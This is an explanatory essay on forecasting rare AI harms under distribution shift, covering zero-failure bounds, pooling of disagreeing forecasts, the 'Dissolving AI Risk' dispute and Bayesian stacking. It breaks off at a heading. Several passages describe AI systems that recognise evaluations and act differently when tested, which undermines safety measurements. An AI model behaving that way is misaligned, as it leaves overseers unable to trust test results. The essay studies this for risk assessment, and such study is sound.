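# Trusting Model-Based Forecasts of Rare AI Outcomes Under Distribution Shift

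## Rare AI outcomes, the models that forecast them, and distribution shift

Forecasts of rare AI outcomes estimate how often AI systems will do very harmful things that they have seldom or never done. A simple case shows most of the difficulty. Before releasing a chatbot, a company tests it on a million prompts and gets no dangerous replies. After release, the chatbot will receive ten billion prompts. How many dangerous replies should the company expect?

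The real gap between testing and deployment is, if anything, larger than in this example. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so ten billion prompts is about four days' traffic. A million test prompts is also far more than the thousands of examples used in the evaluations that Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes.

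Here, a dangerous reply is a *rare outcome*, which means it is so infrequent that the available tests or history contain few or no cases of it. A *forecasting model* is any explicit procedure that turns data and assumptions into a forecast, whether a one-line formula or a large simulation. The *AI system* is the trained model or agent whose behaviour or effects the forecast concerns.

### Three kinds of forecast

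The company wants to know how often a given AI system will do a given rare thing. Its evidence comes from trials, and it can always pay for more of them.

Forecasters of AI progress, by contrast, fit a quantitative model to a series of measurements, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish, and compute when the series will cross a chosen threshold. They have only one history of AI to test their method on, but they can withhold the last few years of data and check whether the method would have predicted them.

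Forecasts of an AI catastrophe rely on judgement because there is not even a data series to extrapolate. A person or panel weighs arguments and analogies to estimate a probability, such as the probability that AI will kill a tenth of humanity before some date. Experts' estimates differ widely. They often include a forecast of AI progress, since the probability depends on when AI systems could become capable of causing such a catastrophe.

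The usual way to check a forecaster is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and the frequencies later observed. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days they gave a 70% chance of rain. Rare outcomes make this check nearly useless. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of some AI disaster at one in a thousand, another puts it at one in 100,000, and a year passes without a disaster. A standard measure, the Brier score, squares the gap between the probability and what happened (1 for a disaster, 0 for none). It gives the two experts penalties of 0.000001 and 0.0000000001, so both look perfect. The first expert gave a disaster-free year a 99.9% chance and the second gave it 99.999%, so the year favours the second expert by a factor of only 1.001. It would take about 3,000 such years to favour the second expert by 20 to 1, while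 a single disaster would favour the first by 100 to 1.

### The rule of three

The figure of 3,000 years comes from a piece of arithmetic that also answers part of the company's question. Let *p* be the probability that a single trial fails. If the trials are independent and *p* stays the same throughout, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have a chance of only one in twenty:

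$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report complication rates of zero. The paper credits the rule to Hanley and applies it when *n* is above 30.

For the chatbot, the ceiling is three dangerous replies per million prompts, or 30,000 over ten billion prompts. The clean test is therefore compatible with anywhere from zero to 30,000 dangerous replies. To lower the ceiling to one expected failure, the company would need to test thirty billion prompts without a failure, three times as many as the chatbot is about to receive.

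The 3 in 3/*n* comes from a one-sided bound. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the 5% error probability between its two ends and so gives about 3.7/*n* at the same confidence. Its calculation also assumes repeated replies to one fixed prompt, so it accounts for randomness in the AI system's replies but not for variety in what people ask.

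The company may want an estimate rather than a ceiling. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) show that if software has run for a time *t₀* without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it a probability of *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failing. The software therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. If we apply the formula to prompts instead of time, the chatbot has about one chance in ten thousand of getting through ten billion prompts without a dangerous reply.

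That seems far too pessimistic to anyone who knows something about the system, and perhaps it is. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using such knowledge. A deliberately cautious bound can do harm when it is used in a later decision, so it is better to state what one believes and carry the full uncertainty through. But that belief needs evidence of its own. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, an observer wants to credit software with a median life of a million hours after testing it for a thousand. The test contributes very little, so the observer must more or less believe in the million hours from the start. Most forecasts of rare AI outcomes likewise depend heavily on prior beliefs that need separate support.

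The rule also assumes that the test caught every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, puts the thoroughness of the search first among the questions to ask about any result of zero failures. If the company's automated grader catches only half of the dangerous replies, the ceiling doubles to 6/*n*. The rule's assumption that trials are independent is just as easy to violate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that software failures cluster because a run of similar inputs can enter a region where the software fails and stay there. The company's million prompts might be a thousand questions, each reworded a thousand times. If the rewording makes no difference to the outcome, the company has effectively run a thousand trials, and its ceiling is three in a thousand.

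Even if the grader is perfect and the prompts are independent, the bound applies only to prompts like those in the test. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about software generally. They say that a product's reliability depends on its environment, that test inputs have to occur in the same proportions as in real use, and that engineers had no method for converting a result from one environment to another.

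### Four ways in which conditions change

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions that produced the evidence and those in which the forecast must hold. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more narrowly. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) describes the two standard cases. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between input and outcome stays the same. In concept shift, only that relation changes. Forecasters of AI must account for both, as well as for growth in scale and reactions to the test.

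A larger number of queries will include worse ones, even though growth in scale doesn't change any single prompt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) isolates this effect by assuming that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round an AI system's safeguards, may fail in thousands of attempts and succeed after a million. ChatGPT grew from 1 billion to 1.2 billion weekly users in 60 days, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Forecasters can try to extrapolate from the riskiest test prompts with *extreme value theory*, which uses the largest values in a sample to estimate how likely even larger ones are.

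A change in the mix of inputs can do more damage, and a test with no failures may not reveal the risk. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision system trained on daytime images and then used at night. The chatbot's overall failure rate is the average of the failure rates for each type of prompt, weighted by each type's share of the traffic. Suppose that one test prompt in 10,000 belongs to a type that produces a dangerous reply once in a thousand times, and that every other type is safe. The test contains about a hundred such prompts, so the company has roughly a 90% chance of seeing no failures. After release, users send this type of prompt more often, and its share rises to one in a hundred. Ten billion prompts now produce about 100,000 dangerous replies, more than three times the supposed ceiling, even though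 the chatbot has not changed since the test.

Such changes in use are normal. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that, six months after signing up, users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried. A company that knows the failure rate for each type of task can recalculate the overall failure rate as the mix of tasks changes, unless the new mix includes a type that was missing from the test.

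Reweighting doesn't help when the mechanism changes, because the same input then leads to a different outcome. A chatbot asked how to free up disk space replies with advice, while an agent that controls the company's servers deletes files in response to the same request. A failure rate measured on the chatbot therefore has no clear bearing on the agent. Institutions can change in the same way. If a laboratory replaces its human code reviewers with AI agents, its earlier accident record describes a process it no longer uses. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind of shift for any method that learns from data, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned.

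The remaining argument, an appeal to similarity, is weaker than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini asked whether experience with automatic landing systems should count towards confidence in fly-by-wire controls, and found that nobody had a measure of similarity that could settle the question. Even if we generously assume that the similarity holds, a record without accidents can leave considerable risk. Suppose a laboratory has released ten AI systems without a serious accident, each release is an independent trial with the same unknown chance of success, and the observer knows nothing about that chance beforehand. After *n* successes in *n* trials, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next trial succeeds. For the eleventh system this is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance of a serious accident.

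People and AI systems may also adapt to the test itself. Attackers study a safeguard and rewrite their prompts, which is why Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt. AI systems can often recognise that they are being evaluated, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, point out that the resulting error can be in either direction. A system may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) recounts a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading AI system because the system mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. More prompts of the same sort would only have tightened the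 bound on how often the system fails when it believes it is being tested.

People can also adapt in response to a forecast. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* shows that introducing a predictor into a decision process can change the relationship it predicts. If governments take precautions because of a warning and the predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning will look like a false alarm when it is scored.

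### Chance, parameters and structure

A forecast can be wrong for different reasons, and more data fixes only some of them. Even if the company knew that its chatbot's failure rate was exactly one in ten billion, the number of dangerous replies would still depend on chance. Over ten billion prompts, there would be a 37% chance of no dangerous reply, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

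The company knows only that the failure rate is probably below three in a million. Doubt about the value of a number inside a forecasting model is parameter uncertainty, and further testing reduces it. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about whether the forecasting model has the right form. For example, there may be no single failure rate, because failures cluster or because the AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. Another billion prompts without a failure would lower the upper bound to about three in a billion but would not reduce the structural uncertainty.

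The same division applies to AI progress, where a model's structure can matter far more than its parameters. Suppose the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every six months, so that it grows 64-fold in three years. If the true doubling time is seven months, it grows about 35-fold, an error that most plans could absorb. But if the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before, task length exceeds every finite value within five years. Early on, with noisy measurements, a forecaster could easily mistake one of these curves for another.

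Littlewood and Strigini describe how software engineers dealt with a similar surplus of models. There were many formulas for predicting software failures, but none was trustworthy for every product, and no one could tell in advance which would suit a given product. So engineers applied several to the product's own failure data and gradually learned which predictions to believe. This is close to a *backtest*, a check of a forecasting method on past outcomes that were withheld from it. Littlewood and Strigini add that this requires future failures to resemble those already observed. A backtest can expose a bad forecasting model, but a good result supports trusting the model only to the extent that future cases resemble past ones.

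The first of three questions for anyone relying on such forecasts is how far disagreement should lower confidence. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasting models or forecasters that answer the same question, and its *disagreement* is the spread of their answers. A narrow spread is reassuring only if the members could have gone wrong independently. For example, ten analysts may agree exactly and all be wrong if they use the same million responses from a chatbot that recognised it was being tested. The spread does not measure their *shared error*, which is the error they have in common.

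Trials offer many chances to check a forecasting model against observations, and the history of AI progress offers a few. A catastrophe that would happen at most once offers almost none, although the steps leading up to it may leave a record.

Some forecasts depend on an *untested condition*, a circumstance for which no observations exist. Forecasters often handle such a circumstance with a *conditional forecast*, which gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition holds, such as the chance of a catastrophe if AI systems come to run AI research without human review. This makes the dependence visible, but someone must still decide how much to trust the probability.

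## What disagreement between models does to a probability

Suppose that two forecasting models estimate the year in which AI systems will first run a laboratory's research without human review. One gives 2028 and the other 2034, each with a standard deviation of one year, and a forecaster has no reason to prefer either. The forecaster's total uncertainty follows from the law of total variance. If *Y* is the quantity and *M* is the forecasting model, then

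$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=E[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid M)]+\mathrm{Var}(E[Y\mid M])$$

The first term is the average variance within the models, and the second is the variance between their central estimates. Here the terms are 1 and 9, so the total variance is 10, nearly all of it from disagreement between the models, and the standard deviation is 3.2 years.

Rare outcomes are usually yes-or-no events, and an event with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), however the models arrive at *p*. Suppose one pair of forecasting models gives 1% and 99%, and in another pair both give 50%. The variance for the first pair is about 0.01 within the models and 0.24 between them. For the second, it is 0.25 within and zero between. Both totals are 0.25, both averages are 50%, and a bet on the event is worth the same in each case. But finding out which model is right would almost settle the question for the first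 pair, and wouldn't change the forecast for the second. So disagreement about a single event doesn't make the average probability less usable, but it shows how far further research might move it.

All this takes for granted that the ensemble's spread is an honest guide to how wrong its members could be. Often it isn't.

### Error that the spread leaves out

Economists often use disagreement among forecasters as a measure of uncertainty. Lahiri and Sheng (2010), in *Measuring forecast uncertainty by disagreement*, split each forecaster's error into a part specific to that forecaster and a part caused by shocks that affect everyone. They show that the uncertainty of the aggregate forecast equals the disagreement plus the variability that forecasters expect from future common shocks, so disagreement alone omits the effect of those shocks. How well disagreement approximates total uncertainty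 depends on how stable the environment is and how far ahead the forecast looks. They found support for this in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members give both single figures and probabilities for ranges of outcomes, so their stated uncertainty can be compared with their disagreement.

By that reasoning, disagreement between forecasters is an especially poor guide to uncertainty in long-range AI forecasts. A new training method or an export ban would make every forecaster wrong in the same direction, and the further ahead they look, the more such shocks they will miss.

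A simple calculation shows how large the omission can be. Ten forecasting models estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance *s*², and the correlation between any two errors is 0.5. The variance of the error in their mean is

$$\frac{s^2}{10}+\frac{9}{10}\times 0.5\,s^2=0.55\,s^2$$

An observer who sees only the ten answers cannot detect the shared half of the error from their spread, because it shifts all ten together. The expected variance of the spread is therefore 0.5*s*². If the observer treats the models as independent and divides this variance by ten, the apparent variance of the mean is 0.05*s*², an eleventh of the true figure.

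Suppose *s* is four years. The observer believes that the mean has a standard error of about 0.9 years, but the true standard error is about three years. If the errors are normally distributed, the observer's 95% interval will contain the right answer only about 45% of the time. The mean of the ten models is slightly less accurate than the mean of two independent models would be. Adding more models with the same correlation would help little, because the variance of the mean would never fall below 0.5*s*².

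Worse, the observer can't infer the correlation from the models' answers. Ten models with independent errors of variance 0.5*s*² would produce the same spread, and for them the observer's calculation would be correct. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to check whether the models' past forecasts missed in the same direction. Climate scientists, who have decades of observations, have tried weighting their models by skill and independence. For an AI catastrophe there are no past misses to compare, so the observer has to estimate the correlation by examining what data and assumptions the forecasters share.

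### Why doubt raises very small probabilities

Extra variance matters most in the tails. Suppose a disaster occurs if some quantity is at least four standard deviations above its forecast, which has a chance of about one in 32,000 under a normal distribution. Now suppose the forecasting models disagree about the central value, and their estimates of it are normally distributed with the same variance as the quantity has within each model. The total standard deviation rises by 41%, which puts the threshold only 2.8 standard deviations away. The chance of disaster rises to about one in 430, while an outcome that had a 50% chance before still has a 50% chance.

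The same thing happens when forecasting models produce probabilities directly. If nine give one in a million and one gives 1%, the average is about 0.1%, a thousand times the majority's figure. Almost all of that average comes from the one high estimate, so it would hardly change if the other nine gave one in a billion. The forecaster may well think the outlier is a bad model, but cutting its weight from a tenth to a thousandth still leaves an average of about one in 90,000, eleven times the majority's figure. For the outlier to contribute less than the other nine combined, its weight would have to be below one in 10,000, and the forecaster would need to be very confident that it is a bad model to set the weight that low.

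Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this reasoning to a single argument. When an expert report concludes that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance, that is the probability given that the report's argument is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the soundness of the argument. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A)$$

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at 10⁻⁹, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The possibility of a flaw then adds 10⁻⁶ to the probability, bringing the total to about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. If the catastrophe did occur, the argument would almost certainly have been flawed.

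A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also think the usual division into model and parameter uncertainty leaves too much out, because the background theory or the arithmetic can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory and knew the stakes, but they predicted a yield of four to eight megatons and got fifteen because their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7.

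Ord and colleagues' main case is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collider might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American machine, put this risk below two in a billion per year of operation, on the grounds that cosmic rays have long produced similar collisions without visible harm. The argument took about thirty steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it a 0.3% chance of being wrong somewhere, far more than the risk it was meant to bound. The argument also passed expert review with a gap in it. After the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. Their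 repaired argument gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues asked what one would have to believe to accept the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are alive, the chance of an error in the safety argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given an error must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%. They could find no substantive case for a figure that low, and concluded that the safety report should not be the last word.

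Layers of argument can reduce the doubt. Ord and colleagues praise the black-hole analysis by Giddings and Mangano for this. It has three layers. Established physics implies that microscopic black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would have been trapped in the Earth long ago, and the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. If each layer had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments can share errors, just as forecasting models can. If the failure of one layer gave the next a 50% chance of failing too, the chance of all three failing would be one in 400.

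The formula is an identity, so a critic has to dispute the numbers put into it. The weak point is the fallback, the probability of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. A mistake in a proof of safety is not evidence of danger, and if the fallback is also one in a billion, the overall probability stays the same. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what the fallback should be for the collider. They argue that the method does not forbid dropping a pencil, because where no plausible mechanism exists, not dropping it is just as likely to end the world. The formula therefore moves the dispute from the argument's own estimate to the fallback, for which there is less evidence.

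For AI systems the fallback is often easier to defend than for black holes, because the failure has a known mechanism. Suppose the chatbot that will answer ten billion prompts has an extrapolated failure rate of one in ten billion, so the company expects one dangerous reply. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the chatbot recognised the tests and behaved unusually well, and that its true failure rate in that case is one in 100,000. The expected number of dangerous replies is now about a thousand, but the company will probably see about one, with a 1% chance of seeing about 100,000.

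Doubt can also lower an estimate. Suppose someone argues that AI has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. A sceptic thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being flawed, and would fall back on an estimate of 1% if it were. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 25.5%. Doubt pulls any starting figure towards the fallback, and Ord and colleagues note that this lowers extremely high estimates just as it raises extremely low ones.

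In proportional terms, however, doubt can multiply a tiny estimate a thousandfold, while an even chance of a flaw can at most halve a large one. Even if the sceptic's fallback is zero rather than 1%, an estimate of 50% falls only to 25%. To get from 50% to 1%, the sceptic must be at least 98% sure that the argument fails, and calling it speculative isn't enough to justify that confidence.

### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

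A sceptical group of forecasters gave a median probability of 0.12% for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and a worried group gave 20%. The arithmetic mean is about 10%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of odds, also called averaging log odds. This method converts each probability *p* to odds *p*/(1 − *p*), takes the square root of the product of the two odds, and converts the result back to a probability. The odds here are about 0.0012 and 0.25, so their geometric mean is 0.0173 and the pooled probability is 1.7%.

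If the sceptics had said one in a billion, the arithmetic mean would still be 10%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall to about one in 63,000. Which average is right depends on where the probabilities came from.

The arithmetic mean is exactly right when one forecaster has the correct model, the others add nothing, and nobody knows which forecaster is correct. The essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends it on these grounds and also argues from consistency. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the others. The arithmetic mean gives each outcome a third, which adds up to 100%, while the geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. A reader replied that one can rescale the three figures to add up to 100%, but then the probability of the first outcome rises from 32.5% to 33.3%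 only because someone asked about the other two.

One argument for the geometric mean of odds is that a group gets the same result whether it pools its forecasts before or after updating on new evidence, provided everyone sees the same evidence and agrees on how strong it is. Each person's odds are multiplied by the same factor, and so is the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean has this property only if the forecasters' weights are updated too. Suppose evidence arrives that is ten times more likely if a catastrophe is coming. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes 1.2% and the worried group's 20% becomes 71%, for an equally weighted average of 36%. Updating the original average of 10% directly gives 53%. The worried group's model gave the new evidence a higher probability, so its weight should rise from 50% to 73%, which brings the average of the updated forecasts to 53% as well. Anyone who uses the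 arithmetic mean therefore has to treat the forecasters as competing models and reweight them by how well they predicted the evidence.

The geometric mean of odds, which is equivalent to averaging log odds, gives extreme answers more influence than averaging probabilities does, so it does better when an extreme answer is a sign of better information. A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who all watch the same stream of evidence but stop at different, unknown moments. Those who stop later tend to have more extreme probabilities, and averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings. The same reader and another reported that it also does better on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. These results are good evidence for ordinary questions with known answers, but they carry less weight for a choice between 1.7% and 10% on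 a question that nobody can score before 2100.

Each rule can also give a clearly wrong answer. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the arithmetic mean is 1%, which makes the ticket seem worth buying. Both rules fail when experts hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a proposition starts at 50% and two experts each find independent evidence that lowers it to 25%. Their combined evidence is nine to one against the proposition, so the right answer is 10%, lower than either expert's figure. If the starting point were 10%, the same two answers of 25% would imply 50%. No rule that uses only the two final answers can distinguish these situations.

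For the two groups above, the arithmetic mean seems easier to defend. The gap between 0.12% and 20% looks like a disagreement between rival pictures of how AI will develop, and the sceptics' lower figure seems unlikely to reflect private knowledge. The arithmetic mean also suits a probability used to weigh costs against expected losses, because expected loss rises in proportion to the probability. But the choice of equal weights matters as much as the choice of rule. If the worried group gets a tenth of the weight, the arithmetic mean is 2.1%, close to what the geometric rule gives with equal weights.

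Another mistake is to average the models' yearly probabilities before compounding them. Suppose one forecasting model gives a 10% yearly chance of a major AI accident and another gives 0.1%. The average is about 5% a year, which compounds to a 65% chance over twenty years. But if one of the two models is right throughout, the twenty-year chance is either 88% or 2%, and the average of those is 45%. The 65% figure is too high because it ignores that each year without an accident would be evidence for the model with the lower estimate.

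### The dispute over *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*

The choice of pooling rule determined the headline figure of a well-known estimate. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates argued that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control artificial general intelligence was about 1.6%, far below what most people who worried about it believed. The essay took its structure from a report by Joe Carlsmith, which breaks the path to catastrophe into six steps that must all happen and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. Multiplying their average answers for each step gave 18.7%, and their direct estimates of the overall risk averaged 23.2%.

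To get from there to 1.6%, Bates borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used to study why no aliens are visible. For each of the six steps, a computer picked one respondent's answer at random. It multiplied the picks to make a synthetic forecast and repeated this 5,000 times. Bates then took the geometric mean of the odds. High and low answers don't cancel out when they are multiplied, because a single answer of 10% lowers the whole product and no other answer can exceed 100% to make up for it. About half of the synthetic forecasts came out below 3%.

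That explanation is correct for the typical product but not for the average. When draws are independent, the mean of a product equals the product of the means, so random sampling cannot lower the arithmetic mean. The arithmetic mean of Bates's 5,000 forecasts was about 9.7%, roughly the product of the arithmetic means of the six answers. The 18.7% was higher because Bates had pooled the answers to each step with the geometric mean of odds, which pulls high probabilities towards 100%. The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from how Bates averaged and at which stage, and the uncertainty in the answers matters only because the geometric mean of odds is sensitive to it.

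Critics objected to using the geometric mean for the last step. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes the synthetic forecasts as possible worlds, some safe and some dangerous. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1% or 31%, the risk before the toss is the arithmetic mean, 16%, and there is no reason to take a geometric mean. In the essay's simulation, about 5% of the worlds had a risk of 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than the entire headline figure.

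The borrowed method worked for aliens because the question there was how likely it is that no civilisations exist, which depends on the full distribution. If a coin toss gives the universe either ten billion civilisations or none, the average of five billion is a poor guide to whether anyone should expect to see one. In Bates's case, by contrast, each simulated output is already a probability of the event in question, and the usual way to combine such probabilities is to average them.

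Bates replied that arguing about which average to use was a distraction, since any single number hides the distribution, and that low-risk and high-risk worlds call for different plans. That would be a good reason to look at the distribution if it described something people could discover about the world. But the survey recorded one number per question from each person. A respondent who says 50% may think the matter is truly a toss-up, or may think it is either nearly certain or nearly impossible but not know which. The simulation treats these two views alike, although they imply very different things about how many worlds are safe.

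A second problem with mixing answers from different people is that someone who is optimistic about one step tends to be optimistic about others. If one respondent gives 20% at each of the six steps and another gives 95%, their own overall forecasts are 0.006% and 74%, with a mean of 37%. Shuffling their answers together creates forecasts that neither person would accept. Each step then averages 57.5%, and the mean forecast falls to 3.6%. Bates had called the method brittle to correlated answers, and in response to critics compared the shuffled forecasts with the products of each respondent's own answers.

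| How the six answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the arithmetic mean, but the choice between the arithmetic and geometric columns matters far more. The geometric figures are low because of a few very low answers. When Bates removed the lowest ones at a reader's suggestion, 1.6% became about 7%. Bates also accepted that 1.6% was lower than almost every respondent's own estimate of the overall risk, which is odd for a summary of their opinions. If the respondents are rival models of the same risk, the survey supports a figure nearer to 17%.

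The calculation may not support any estimate of the actual risk. The survey respondents came from communities that already took AI risk seriously, so they may well share errors that no pooling rule can remove. Every version of the calculation also uses the same structure, which Bates acknowledged treats the problem as though only one dangerous AI system will ever exist. If ten systems each carried an independent 1.6% risk, the chance that at least one caused a catastrophe would be about 15%. We can't tell from the survey whether the calculation's structure or Carlsmith's is closer to the truth.

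### When every candidate model is wrong

So far the weights have come from nowhere in particular. Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to learn them from data. It starts with a prior probability for each forecasting model *Mᵢ*, multiplies that by the probability the model gave to the observed data *D*, and rescales the results to add up to one. The pooled forecast is then a weighted arithmetic mean:

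$$P(X\mid D)=\sum_i P(X\mid M_i,D)\,P(M_i\mid D)$$

*On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) stresses that conventional Bayesian model averaging assumes the true model is among the candidates. If it is, the averaging is just probability theory, and the weight will normally gather on the true model as data accumulate. Statisticians call this the M-closed case. Following Bernardo and Smith, *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) distinguishes it from two others. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists and people can conceive of it, but they can't write it down or use it directly. In an M-open problem, they can't specify the true model at all. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world are surely M-open.

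*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example of what goes wrong there. An analyst considers only two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. If the coin is fair, both are equally wrong, but the analyst is unlikely to stay undecided, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% hypothesis by four and each tail divides them by four. Suppose 1,000 tosses produce 505 heads and 495 tails. The surplus of ten heads favours the 80% hypothesis by 4¹⁰, or more than a million to one. The analyst now forecasts an 80% chance of heads on the next toss, even though only 50.5% of the tosses so far were heads. A surplus of at least ten, of either heads or tails, occurs in more than three-quarters of such experiments.

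The between-model term in the law of total variance is now close to zero because one of the two hypotheses has almost no weight. They still disagree as much as before, but the pooled forecast no longer reflects it. Letting the coin's bias take any value between 20% and 80% fixes this toy case because the set then includes the true bias, but AI forecasters can't count on finding a set of models wide enough to include the truth.

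The same thing happens in real research. Evolutionary biologists had long noticed that Bayesian methods gave suspiciously high probabilities to particular family trees of species. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) explains this by showing that when several models are nearly equally wrong, Bayesian methods tend to assign a very high probability to one and very low probabilities to the others. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents cases in macroeconomics and neuroscience where one model received almost all the weight even though other measures of fit showed little difference between the candidates.

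In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) recommend setting the weights by stacking instead. Stacking leaves out each observation in turn, uses every model to predict it from the rest, and chooses the weights whose combined predictions score best. The goal is a useful mixture rather than the identification of the true model. For the 1,000 coin tosses, stacking would put 51% of the weight on the 80% hypothesis and 49% on the other, giving a forecast of 50.5%. This forecast is good even though both models are wrong, because one is too high and the other too low.

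Researchers have already applied stacking to forecasting models written by AI systems. In Large Language Bayes, a language model generates many candidate statistical models, which are combined using Bayesian weights. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect a true model among the candidates, so nearly all the weight can go to a single wrong one. It uses stacking instead.

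For rare outcomes, stacking removes the false confidence but doesn't add the missing evidence. It scores models on what has been observed, and two models can predict everyday incidents equally well while one puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at one in a million and the other at 1%. A hundred years without a catastrophe would favour the lower figure by less than three to one. The weight on the 1% model, which determines nearly all of the averaged probability, therefore has to be based on arguments about how a catastrophe would happen.

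## What agreement between models shows when conditions change

Two models can match every observation so far and still make opposite predictions about a new situation. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far this limits someone who watches an AI system in one environment and wants to predict its behaviour in another. They assume, in the observer's favour, that the AI system acts on an internal model of cause and effect and always chooses the best action according to that model. They also assume that the internal model is correct about what each action does in the training environment, a condition they call grounding.

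Their example is a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that blood pressure also affects. Patients belong to five equally common hidden types. In training, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, so the system prescribes B. Doctors now want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a target level that two of the five types have without the drug. The table shows two internal models the system might have.

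| Patient type | Already at target level | Works without second drug | Works with it, Model 1 | Works with it, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | B | B | B |
| 2 | yes | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| 3 | no | B | neither | A |
| 4 | no | A | B | A |
| 5 | no | neither | B | A |

Both models fit the training data perfectly. They also agree about patients of types 1 and 2, since the second drug changes nothing for those patients. They differ only about types 3, 4 and 5, which nobody has observed at the target level. Under Model 1, A works for 20% of patients on the second drug and B for 80%, so the system keeps prescribing B. Under Model 2, the rates are 80% and 40%, so it switches to A. More data from the training environment would never show which model the system has.

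Asking several analysts to infer the internal model from these records might not help. They would agree about every patient in the records whichever model each of them chose, and the gap would show only if some chose Model 1 and others chose Model 2.

### When an observer can rule something out

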